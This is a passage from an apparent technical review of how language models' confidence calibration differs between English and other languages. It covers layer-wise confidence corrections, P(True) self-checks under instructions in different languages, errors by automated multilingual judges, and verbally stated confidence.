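| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Seven of the eight models had a higher ECE outside English. The exception was Olmo3, which had the worst English calibration of the eight. Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions to estimate the margin of error. For Olmo3, Phi and Qwen3, the 95% intervals for English and the other languages overlapped, so Qwen3's gap of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

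The drop in AUROC is more consistent. It appears in every model, and the intervals overlap only for Olmo3. LLaMA3's accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 41.5%, so some of the drop may be a by-product of weaker performance, an effect Servajean and Servajean describe.

Zhou and colleagues link the size of the ECE gap to multilingual training. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages and has a gap of 5.5 points, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. Comparing two models from the same developer removes some other differences, but Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text.

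On Belebele, LLaMA3's ECE was 4.0% in English and averaged 10.9% over all language variants. Languages with a larger share of web pages tended to have better Brier scores and AUROC (rank correlations of −0.59 and 0.66). ECE followed this pattern less closely. It was 2.1% in Lao, where LLaMA3 answered 32.5% of the questions correctly, and 29.9% in Japanese, where it answered 66.5% correctly. As with Yoruba on MMMLU, the low ECE in Lao is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

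### Underconfident LLaMA3, overconfident Aya

In English, LLaMA3's average confidence was 58.8% and its accuracy was 61.2%. It was underconfident in the other languages, where its confidence averaged 34.5% and its accuracy 41.2%. About 79% of its right answers in those languages had a confidence below 50%, compared with 26% in English. On average, its confidence was 23.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones in English, but only 6.3 points higher in the other languages.

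The 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse was overconfident in every language, including English. On a separate set of MMMLU questions, its confidence averaged 76.9%, while its accuracy was 48.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between Aya and LLaMA3 to how they were trained. They say Meta aligned LLaMA3 mainly in English, while Aya's developers aimed for broad language coverage and paid less attention to calibration.

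In the tests by Du and colleagues, confidence fell less than accuracy on average outside English. This shift towards overconfidence appeared in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, so underconfidence outside English is not a general rule.

Part of LLaMA3's underconfidence may also come from how the study measured confidence. The appendix says the probabilities of the four options add up to 1, which would make the largest at least 25%, yet LLaMA3's average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese. Some probability must have gone to tokens other than the four letters. This can make a model look underconfident when it is only likely to answer in a different format. For example, if a model gives "A" 24%, the other three letters 3% each, and a space or line break the remaining 67%, its measured confidence in A is 24%, but its confidence among the four options is 24/33,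 or 73%.

### The Chinese figures do not fit together

LLaMA3's results for Chinese on MMMLU are odd. Accuracy was 23.1%, below chance, and AUROC was 0.506. The ECE of 41.9% was the worst of any language, while the Brier score of 0.196 was among the best.

Zhou and colleagues explain in an appendix that the Brier score rewards low confidence in answers that are mostly wrong, while ECE measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy within each bin. But there was little mismatch, since confidence averaged 23.2% and accuracy was 23.1%.

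In fact, an ECE of 41.9% is impossible here. Sorting answers into bins lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so ECE can never exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome. That distance, in turn, can't exceed the square root of the Brier score:

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |p_i - y_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{Brier}}$$

The appendix gives LLaMA3's average confidence in Chinese as 22.2% for right answers and 23.6% for wrong ones. The average distance is therefore

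$$0.231 \times (1 - 0.222) + 0.769 \times 0.236 \approx 0.36$$

The Brier score is compatible with these averages, but an ECE above 36% is not.

Ten other results in the appendices break the second limit, all from Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi in languages where accuracy was below 14%. For example, Mistral's results in Bengali have an ECE of 49.7% and a Brier score of 0.117, but a Brier score that low allows an ECE of at most 34%.

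One possible cause is that the calculation weighted all ten confidence bins equally, however few answers they held. If accuracy is near zero in every bin, an unweighted average will be close to the average of the bins' midpoints, 50%. Mistral in Bengali (accuracy 0.1%) is at 49.7%, and DeepSeek in Korean (accuracy 1.1%) is at 49.1%. But Zhou and colleagues cite the standard definition, which weights each bin by its number of answers, so this is only a guess and the Chinese figure remains unexplained.

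If the guess is right, a few answers with unusual confidence could account for much of the reported ECE. In Swahili, LLaMA3's average confidence (31.5%) was close to its accuracy (32.2%), but its ECE was 23.8%.

The low accuracies have a separate cause. An accuracy of 0.1% is so far below chance that it points to a failure in producing or reading the answer. An earlier workshop version of the study provides direct evidence for Chinese. When Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA3's answers from intermediate layers, its accuracy rose from 23.1% to between 47.8% and 49.9%. The intermediate layers had the information to answer about half the questions, but much of it did not reach the output.

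Leaving out Chinese lowers LLaMA3's average non-English ECE only to about 22%. Mistral's accuracy is below chance in seven of the 14 languages. In the other seven, its ECE averages 25.8%, compared with 23.9% in English, so excluding the below-chance languages removes most of its gap with English.

Zhou and colleagues also scored LLaMA3 in two other ways, using 200 questions per language. When they compared the probabilities of the full option texts, ECE was 20.1% in English and 27.0% in other languages. When they let the model write its answer, ECE was 6.7% in English and 12.2% in other languages. There is good evidence that LLaMA3 is worse calibrated outside English, but the fivefold difference in the main results is probably an overestimate.

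### Confidence in earlier layers

To find out where calibration goes wrong, Zhou and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to every layer, as the logit lens does. They kept the answer that the last layer $L$ gives, and took as the confidence of layer $j$ the probability which that layer assigns to the same answer:

$$\text{Conf}_j = p^{(j)}_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_v \, p^{(L)}_v$$

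They then calculated ECE for each layer. Accuracy stays the same throughout, because the answer never changes.

In English, LLaMA3's calibration improved with depth and was best at the final layer. *Calibration Across Layers*, by Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, similarly found that later layers correct a model's confidence on MMLU. In many other languages, calibration was best at layer 24 of 32 or later, then worsened before the output. Taking confidence from layer 29 instead of the last layer lowered LLaMA3's ECE by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but slightly worsened calibration in English. Aya's best layers began at 26, and the other model families showed a similar pattern.

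*Beyond the Final Layer* turns this into a correction called LACE, for Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble. For each language $k$, it uses questions with known answers to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final one, then averages their probabilities:

$$G_k = \{\, j : \text{ECE}_j^{(k)} < \text{ECE}_L^{(k)} \,\}, \qquad p^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{j \in G_k} p^{(j)}$$

LACE requires no further training of the model. It can be followed by isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that never decreases. The table shows results on MMMLU questions that were not used to choose the layers.

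| Model | Source of confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, 8B | Final layer | 22.4% | 0.230 | 0.64 |
| | Best single layer | 14.3% | 0.228 | 0.71 |
| | LACE | 6.0% | 0.205 | 0.73 |
| | LACE and isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.205 | 0.69 |
| Aya, 8B | Final layer | 24.4% | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| | Best single layer | 17.6% | 0.271 | 0.67 |
| | LACE | 11.4% | 0.227 | 0.68 |
| | LACE and isotonic regression | 3.5% | 0.215 | 0.67 |
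| LLaMA, 70B | Final layer | 23.5% | 0.221 | 0.65 |
| | Best single layer | 16.3% | 0.161 | 0.85 |
| | LACE | 6.1% | 0.158 | 0.79 |
| | LACE and isotonic regression | 2.8% | 0.154 | 0.79 |

The 70-billion-parameter model was no better calibrated at its final layer than the small one, so scale alone did not solve the problem. Brier scores and AUROC don't depend on bins, which makes them useful given the doubts about ECE. Both improved under LACE in the two LLaMA models, so these models' earlier layers contain information about which answers are right that the final probabilities partly lose. Aya's AUROC hardly changed, and its earlier layers mainly lowered confidence.

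A simpler correction might achieve some of the same gains. Isotonic regression on Aya's final layer, with one curve for all languages, lowered its ECE to 9.2%, which is better than LACE alone. One shared curve did little for LLaMA3 (20.2%), presumably because its errors differ more between languages. The table doesn't include the final layer with a separate curve for each language. Du and colleagues tried something close to this in their own models. They rescaled the final probabilities with one constant per language, fitted on 500 questions, and ECE fell from 4.1% to 2.9%.

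LACE also needs labelled questions in each language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000. With 500, it chose nearly the same layers, but with 100 the overlap was only about half. Misidentifying the language of a fifth of the questions raised LLaMA3's ECE by just 0.3 points. Choosing the layers on a different benchmark worsened calibration more. With layers chosen on Belebele, LLaMA3's ECE on MMMLU fell only to 15.6%.

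### Is English-centred alignment the cause?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that alignment, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, adapts the final layer to English at the expense of other languages. They point out that this training acts most directly on the output and that the models with the most English-centred alignment have the largest gaps. They also cite the research on shared representations in earlier layers.

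This evidence is indirect because the study did not compare the same model before and after alignment, and the models also differ in their pre-training. Aya counts against the explanation because its developers designed it for many languages, yet its calibration still peaks before the final layer. Converting a concept into the words of another language is not an obvious cause either, because the answer is a single letter. A change in the expected answer format, as in the invented example above, could also weaken the final layer's confidence.

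Du and colleagues fine-tuned three models on English examples alone and measured, before and after, how much more overconfident each was in other languages than in English. This gap fell from 2.5 points to 0.9 for Qwen3.8 and from 2.5 to 1.2 for Qwen3.5. For Gemma 4 it fell from 3.0 to 2.1, a change small enough to be noise. So training in English does not by itself make calibration worse in other languages. However, they trained the models to give good probabilities for a set of options, which is quite different from training an assistant to give answers that people like. Huang, Lu and colleagues, in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning*, found that confidence can rise without a gain in accuracy. That would help to explain a model like Aya, but LLaMA3 has the opposite problem on multiple-choice questions.

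### When the model writes out its reasoning

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with answers that LLaMA3 wrote itself. On MGSM, it worked through each problem before giving a numerical answer, and on MKQA, a set of factual questions, it gave a short answer. They measured confidence in four ways, including the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. Averaged over the four measures, ECE was 14.7% in English and 30.1% in the other languages on MGSM, and 17.6% in English and 35.4% in the other languages on MKQA. The gap appeared on both tasks with three of the measures, but only on MKQA with P(True).

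LLaMA3 was overconfident on MGSM when token probabilities were used to measure its confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its average confidence. That sum lies between 84% and 87% in all eight languages, although accuracy ranged from 65.6% in English to 14.0% in Bengali. Confidence probably stayed high because token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and a wrong calculation can be worded very predictably. The results are grouped by the language of the question, so they can't show whether the language of the reasoning made a difference.

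Here too, some late-middle layer always had a lower ECE than the final one outside English, by between 10 and 64 points. The largest gain was in Bengali, where accuracy on the 100 questions used was 18% and ECE fell from 66.0% to 1.6%. However, a layer could score well there without telling right answers from wrong ones, by giving nearly every answer a confidence of about 18%. The researchers also chose each of these layers using the same questions they scored it on. When they used separate questions for choosing and testing, LACE halved the ECE outside English, from 38.4% to 19.3%, but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%. On MKQA, it lowered the ECE outside English only from 25.7% to 21.1%.

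### Who bears the cost

Developers use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a larger model or a person. With a threshold set for 95% accuracy in English, the models Du and colleagues tested were only 90% accurate in Tamil, about the same as in Swahili. Reaching 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English, so Tamil speakers would more often have to wait for a larger model or a person.

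The harm can fall differently when a system handles questions in several languages but can send only a limited number to the larger model. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated such a system with three pairs of small and large models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 3 to 4 billion. The questions were in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. For each question, the system measured how far the small model's top-ranked option was ahead of the second. It then sent the half of the questions with the smallest leads to the large model.

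Selecting questions by confidence worked better than selecting them at random on two of the three tasks, by 1.4 to 4.7 points of accuracy in reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 in sorting texts by topic. It made no consistent difference on harder questions of knowledge and reasoning. The small models got between 63% and 86% wrong even among the fifth of those questions where they were most confident. With perfect selection, the large models would have corrected many more errors, bringing accuracy to between 33% and 36%, compared with 20% to 25% when questions were selected by confidence.

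The system also escalated questions to the large model at different rates across languages. The largest gap between two languages was 30 percentage points, for Qwen3 on reading comprehension. On average, the system escalated 44% of English questions, compared with 51% to 53% in the other three languages. But English had the lowest rate in only five of the nine combinations of task and model family, while Bangla had the lowest in three and Urdu in one.

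Hossen and colleagues then gave every language the same quota. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in seven of the nine combinations. English gained 1.35 points on average, and the other three languages lost between 0.3 and 0.6. English had already been the most accurate of the four, even though it had received the least help.

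## Separating the languages of the question, the answer and the self-check

In the multiple-choice tests by Zhou and colleagues, only the language of the question really changed. Real systems mix languages more freely. For example, a company might use an English instruction to check its model's answers to customers who write in Hindi. To study such mixtures, researchers need a confidence measure in which the question, the answer and the self-check all appear as text that they can translate separately. One such measure is P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

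### How P(True) works

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. A model answers a question, then a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The researchers read the probabilities of the two options directly. Without solved examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and improved AUROC much less.

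Yeom and colleagues calculate P(True) from the logits of the first token the model would write:

$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma\Bigl(\max_{t \in T} \ell_t - \max_{f \in F} \ell_f\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$. The set $T$ contains "True" and "true", each with and without a leading space, and $F$ contains the same variants of "False". If the best "True" logit is 2 above the best "False" logit, P(True) is 0.88, and if the two are equal, it is 0.5. Other tokens don't enter the formula, so a high probability of beginning with a line break doesn't make a model look less confident. This avoids a problem that may have affected LLaMA3 on multiple-choice questions.

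### General questions and questions about one country

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, compared P(True) with the average probability of the answer's tokens and with a probability the model states as a number. They tested English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They also separated general questions, such as arithmetic and school science, from questions tied to one country, such as which Japanese city is known for its deer.

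For the general questions, GPT-4 translated four English test sets, and the researchers dropped items whose versions seemed to differ in meaning. Averaged over the test sets and the three measures, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 in every language, while its ECE was 23% in English and 30% to 41% in the others. Xue and colleagues conclude that English is better calibrated, but the Llama 3.1 results support this less clearly. Its ECE was about 34% in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but 23% in both French and English. With P(True) alone, it was better calibrated in French than in English (17% compared with 22%).

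On the country-specific questions, Llama 3.1 was generally more accurate when prompted in the country's language. Xue and colleagues used this to develop a method in which the model first identifies the language that fits the question, then answers in it. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 77.7% for the best single language, and ECE was 10.3% instead of 12.2%.

These gains are small. The whole prompt changed language at once, so they could come from recalling a fact about Japan, expressing it, or judging it afterwards.

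### Three languages varied separately

In October 2026, Yeom and colleagues varied the languages of the question, the answer and the self-check separately. They used English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, with 960 questions from each of three sets: MMMLU, TriviaQA and a new version of Xue and colleagues' country-specific set, called LSQA. Ten open-weight models answered every question in all 36 combinations of question language and requested answer language. Each model then judged each of its answers once under instructions in each of the six languages, for a total of 6.2 million self-checks.

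The answer was word-for-word identical across the six instructions, so the verifier language could change a model's confidence but not its accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored.

The effect of language on accuracy depended on the test. On MMMLU, models scored 19.8 percentage points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. The requested answer language changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points, partly because the models gave the option letter before writing anything in that language. On TriviaQA, the question language and the answer language both affected accuracy.

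On LSQA, accuracy was 61% when the question and answer were both in the language of the culture concerned, and 49% when neither was. After adjusting for how strong the models are in each language, Yeom and colleagues found that using Korean for Korean topics and Hindi for Hindi topics added 17 to 19 points. This advantage did not appear in the unadjusted scores, which included questions and answers in English, where the models are generally stronger.

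Models often did not answer in the requested language. In a sample the researchers read themselves, only 61% of answers were clearly in the requested language, and only 34% when the prompt asked for English. The results for answer language therefore reflect which language was requested, whether or not the model used it.

### Better ranking without better calibration

Matching the answer language to the question language raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on LSQA and TriviaQA, and matching it to the self-check language had an effect of similar size. Both effects appeared in at least nine of the ten models, but they were not additive. On LSQA, the estimated gains were 0.024 and 0.028, yet using one language for the question, answer and self-check gained only 0.026 in total. On MMMLU, the effects were around 0.005 and disappeared when Yeom and colleagues kept only answers in the requested language.

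Neither match improved calibration on LSQA or TriviaQA. Estimated ECE rose by about 0.015 when the question and answer were in the same language, but the direction of the change varied too much between models to establish that matching makes calibration worse. A developer who makes a system answer in the user's language may therefore get a slightly better ranking of its answers, but would still have to correct the confidence values.

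Some of the AUROC gain from matching question and answer may come from the scoring. On these two sets an automated judge, another language model, decided which answers were right. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.5% of answers when question and answer shared a language, and on 84.5% when they did not. Yeom and colleagues warn that this difference can affect their comparison. To see how much, suppose that a share $d$ of the "right" labels and the same share of the "wrong" labels are mistaken, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's confidence. Then

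$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2d)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If the true AUROC were 0.85 in both cases, the measured values would be 0.79 for matching languages and 0.74 for different ones. This 0.05 difference is larger than the effect Yeom and colleagues found, so label errors could plausibly explain the whole gain, although the assumptions are crude and the human sample was small. The gain from matching the answer and verifier languages is better supported, because that comparison uses identical answers with identical labels.

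### One answer under six instructions

Changing only the verifier language moved average ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by at most 0.02. An instruction that raises or lowers confidence in every answer alike would do this, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three sets, and Korean or Chinese ones the highest. The shift is small next to the overall ECE of 0.27 to 0.37, but it was enough to change how models compared. When Yeom and colleagues switched the instruction from English to the other languages and left everything else in English, Llama-3.2-3B fell from second to ninth out of ten models for calibration.

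Single answers can move much further than the averages. One model, asked in English when the Great Fire of London occurred, replied in French that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. This is correct. The same model then judged that reply under each instruction:

| Verifier language | P(True) |
|---|---|
| English | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.0001 |
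| Hindi | 0.00000003 |

A system that accepts answers above 0.5 would keep this one under English or French instructions and reject it under the other four. The Hindi value means that "False" led "True" by about 17 logits, so the model confidently rejected the date. The English and French results show that the model had the information to endorse the date, but the self-check in Hindi did not use it.

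Yeom and colleagues chose this extreme case because it had the widest range among 109 answers whose labels their reviewers had confirmed. Another correct answer, which named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* as the play with a fairy called Cobweb, scored at least 0.999 under all six instructions.

### Is it the language or the wording?

Yeom and colleagues used one template per test set, so they tested each verifier language with a single translation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the wording of a self-check can matter in some settings even when the language stays the same. The higher ECE under Korean instructions might therefore come from the particular Korean wording rather than the language itself. Testing several paraphrases in each language would show whether ECE varies more between languages than within them.

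The labels are another possible cause. Every instruction, whatever its language, asked for the English word "True" or "False", so the model had to connect a Hindi question about correctness, for example, to an English label. Yeom and colleagues had a good reason to use English labels. "True" and "False" are single tokens in all ten models, but for French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, most of the models split at least one of the translated words into several tokens. The first token of a French label would often be a single letter. Xue and colleagues translated the labels, which avoids mixing languages but makes a first-token probability harder to interpret.

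Research on models that judge text written by people or other models hints at how instructions in another language go wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, gave six low-cost models the same Korean support dialogues with criteria written in either Korean or English. Verdicts differed between the two versions in 10.8% of cases for plainly worded criteria and in 15% to 16% for those with a negation, condition or exception. In one case, the Korean criterion said that the counsellor does not finish "without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but judged that this broke the rule.

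The share of changed verdicts ranged from 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 20.9% for GPT-5.4 nano, which suggests that stronger models may be less sensitive to the language of an instruction. But Claude wrote the test materials, which may have given the Claude models an advantage. Han and Kim had no human labels, so they can't tell which language led to better verdicts.

Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, found that the language of the instructions had almost no effect on accuracy. They tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of decisions instead of writing text, by having it judge supplied answers to exam questions in 22 languages. The instructions were either in English or in the language of the question. Balanced accuracy, the average of Jev's success rates on right and wrong answers, was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated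 ones.

This result does not rule out an effect on calibration. Balanced accuracy changes only when a probability crosses 0.5, so Jev's confidence could have shifted without changing the score. Jev was also judging answers the researchers supplied, and a model may treat its own answers differently.

### When the scorer is wrong

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers are right, and automated judges can make different mistakes in different languages. Yeom and colleagues first scored MMMLU answers with M-Prometheus-14B, an open model built for multilingual judging, and found accuracy only 0.038 higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. When they instead checked whether the chosen option letter was correct, the gap was 0.198.

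They found the problem by reading a sample of answers. The judge had marked 66% of the sampled MMMLU answers correct, while the human reviewers marked 38% correct. The figures differed partly because the reviewers also rejected answers that gave the right letter with a wrong explanation. But the judge also accepted 55 answers that chose the wrong option, and gave full marks to one of them, about embryonic development. Matching the option letter agreed with the reviewers' verdict on the chosen option in 98% of cases.

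The gap shrank from 0.198 to 0.038, so the judge must have inflated accuracy by 16 points more on Hindi questions than on English ones. This would distort calibration just as badly. An overconfident model would seem much less overconfident in Hindi than it was, because the judge had marked many of its confident mistakes as correct. The 0.198 gap is also inexact, because mistranslated options lowered accuracy on the Hindi questions. Yeom and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the question's language.

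The same judge was too strict on the other two sets. On LSQA, when the prompt requested Hindi, the share of answers it marked correct was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewers' share, but there was no difference for English or Korean. These figures are rough because there were only about 50 answers per language. If the Hindi figure is right, a model with perfect calibration in Hindi would look overconfident by 14 points.

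Other judges have similar problems. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found that judges agreed less with their own English verdicts when the same content was in a low-resource language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) reports that 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts changed with the language of the material. Judges shown two translations of the same answer had no consistent preference for English, so a simple correction for English favouritism would not fix the problem.

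The direction of the errors also depends on the judge. In low-resource languages, 8.3% of Jev's verdicts changed from rejecting a wrong answer in English to accepting it in the other language, compared with 1.0% for GPT-6.1. Qwen3.8-27B mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected right answers. A study scored by Jev would therefore tend to understate model errors in these languages, and one scored by Qwen would tend to overstate them. Researchers need to check the judge against human labels in every language they compare.

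### An English self-check on maths in other languages

In another odd result, Zhou and colleagues, who used an English self-check throughout, found that LLaMA3's calibration gap between English and other languages almost disappeared with P(True) on the MGSM maths problems. ECE based on token probabilities was 19% in English and averaged 43% in the other languages. With P(True), it was 11.0% in English and 12.6% in the others.

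Zhou and colleagues suggest that the English instruction dominated the model's judgment and hid differences between languages. If so, a developer who uses English self-checks everywhere might not notice that a system is less reliable in Bengali. But their own results make this explanation doubtful, because the gap remained under the same English instruction on the factual questions of MKQA, where ECE was 19% in English and 32% in the other languages.

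The MGSM figures also imply that P(True) varied strongly with the language of the problem. Under the standard definition, ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. In English, accuracy was 65.6%, so average confidence must have been at least 54.6%. In Bengali, accuracy was 14.0% and ECE was 12.2%, so average confidence can't have been above 26.2%. Average confidence was therefore at least 28 points lower in Bengali than in English. If the English instruction had dominated the judgment, average confidence should have been much the same in both languages.

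The unexplained ECE values elsewhere in the study leave some doubt about this calculation. If it holds, the small gap is partly a success for P(True), because its values fell along with accuracy. LLaMA3 may have recognised individual Bengali solutions as wrong, or it may have given low confidence to everything in Bengali. ECE doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Running the same check with instructions in each language would show whether English made any difference.

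### Thinking language was not tested

None of Yeom and colleagues' models wrote a reasoning trace before answering or judging the answer. The researchers turned off reasoning in Qwen3-8B, the only model that reasons by default, after two-thirds of its answers reached the 256-token limit mid-trace.

The researchers repeated the LSQA self-checks with Qwen3-8B's prompt set to reasoning mode, but they read the logits for "True" and "False" before the model had written any reasoning. The test therefore doesn't show how reasoning, in any language, affects self-assessment. AUROC dropped from 0.862 to 0.572, close to chance. ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.143, which looks like better calibration, but the median P(True) also fell from 1.000 to 0.516, so the model no longer gave a clear verdict on most answers. This is probably because the model would normally start a reasoning trace at that point, so the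 logits for "True" and "False" mean little there.

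## Confidence that models state in words and numbers

P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which most users of a chatbot don't have. They can only ask the model how sure it is, or notice whether it writes "definitely" or "perhaps". This generated text may reflect an internal signal that the answer is right or wrong, but it also depends on how people in the training text express certainty, which varies between languages.

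### A number is also a piece of text

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, collected stated confidence and token probabilities from five small open models on the same English questions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam set with ten options per question, the models got 16% to 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. On four easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

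The confidence figures that models state tend to fall in a narrow, high range. In *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023), ChatGPT rarely stated a confidence below 50%, and on one task 80% was its most common figure in every language. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) found slightly lower confidence for non-English texts (0.77) than for English ones (0.81). But confidence rarely fell below 7 on a scale of 1 to 9, even for Greek textbooks, whose readability the models rated inaccurately.

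The way a model reports its confidence can also affect how overconfident it is. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and not in the white one, so it might be in the blue one. On puzzles like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

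When the researchers repeated the test in words, the model correctly expressed uncertainty in 64% of such cases in Chinese and 44% in Italian. Strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty in English raised these figures to 71% and 57%. The model's signals of uncertainty therefore seem partly shared between languages. However, Mazzaccara and colleagues applied the change only to wrongly certain answers, so more hedging could improve the results but not worsen them.

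Even a faithful translation of a phrase can change how much certainty it expresses. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked models to turn 17 phrases that express likelihood into percentages. GPT-4's median answers in English and Chinese differed by 10 percentage points for "highly likely" and by 40 for "we doubt". The difference for "we doubt" may arise because 怀疑, a common translation of "doubt", can also mean "suspect". Most of the other differences were small.

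### Confidence before and after answering

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared English with Marathi, a language of western India, in two large commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before attempting a problem, each model estimated its chance of solving it, from 0 to 100%. It then worked through the problem and answered. Finally, given the question and its answer again, it estimated the probability that the answer was right.

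The questions were 750 trivia items from TriviaQA, 500 maths problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Kale translated them into Marathi with Google Translate, and native speakers checked samples. The instructions were also in Marathi, so the language of the question and the language of the self-assessment changed together. Kale doesn't report which language the models reasoned in.

The table gives ECE in English and how much it changed in Marathi.

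| Model | Task | Before answering, English | Change in Marathi | After answering, English | Change in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | +0.010 | 0.194 | −0.005 |
| | Maths | 0.381 | +0.030 | 0.315 | −0.016 |
| | Logic | 0.483 | +0.028 | 0.286 | +0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | +0.051 | 0.077 | +0.045 |
| | Maths | 0.188 | +0.004 | 0.108 | +0.016 |
| | Logic | 0.341 | −0.009 | 0.472 | +0.040 |

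GPT-5.4's calibration changed little, and every change was smaller than the margin of error on the English figure. But its calibration was already poor in English. The clearest decline was in Claude's answers to trivia questions, which had the best English calibration in the table.

Answering before stating its confidence improved GPT-5.4's estimates on maths and logic but made almost no difference on trivia. On maths problems, the AUROC of Claude's confidence rose from 0.500 (chance) before solving to 0.791 afterwards. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration and ranking both got worse after it answered. Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty.

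A limit of 450 tokens on each output complicates these comparisons. It could cut off a long solution before the final answer. A model's first estimate would not account for this, but its second might. If Marathi text takes more tokens than English, the limit would also affect Marathi more.

### Local questions and confident mistakes

Calibration was much worse on 201 questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports, such as which city a politician toured in 2023, than on the translated trivia. GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.421 for confidence stated before answering and 0.287 for confidence stated afterwards, compared with 0.205 and 0.189 on the trivia. Claude's was 0.378 and 0.255, compared with 0.122 both times.

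GPT-5.4's AUROC fell from 0.567 on English trivia to 0.521 on the local questions when it stated its confidence before answering, and from 0.606 to 0.579 when it did so afterwards. These drops are about the size of the margin of error or smaller. Its confidence already separated right answers from wrong ones poorly in English, so the local questions differed mainly in having a larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

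Kale cautions that the two Marathi sets differ in more than how local their questions are. A question about a politician's tour may be more obscure than a typical trivia question, and human reviewers gave partial credit on the local set. Asking the same 201 questions in English would show how much of the difference comes from language.

Two reviewers also sorted 200 wrong answers by type of mistake. Average confidence was highest for hallucinations, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and lowest for reasoning errors. This partly follows from the definitions, because the reviewers counted an answer as a hallucination if the model invented facts confidently and as a knowledge gap if it openly hedged. Kale doesn't separate these results by language.

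### Why GPT-5.4's gap looks so small

GPT-5.4's ECE rose by at most 3 points in Marathi. In the multiple-choice tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3's ECE was 18.5 points higher outside English. The two studies differ in model size, the method of eliciting confidence, and the kind of question, any of which could explain the gap.

Xue and colleagues measured confidence in several ways on the same models and questions, so their results isolate the effect of the measurement method. The table shows averages over their four general test sets, and "other" is the average over the four non-English languages.

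| Model | Measure | ECE, English | ECE, other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Token probability | 15.0% | 30.8% | 15.8 points |
| | Stated number | 31.8% | 35.1% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Token probability | 26.9% | 37.5% | 10.6 points |
| | Stated number | 19.0% | 29.8% | 10.8 points |

When models stated their confidence as a number, the small Llama model's average calibration gap between languages was about as small as GPT-5.4's. It shrank mainly because the model's calibration in English became much worse. GPT-3.5's gap hardly changed, so asking for a number doesn't always hide differences between languages.

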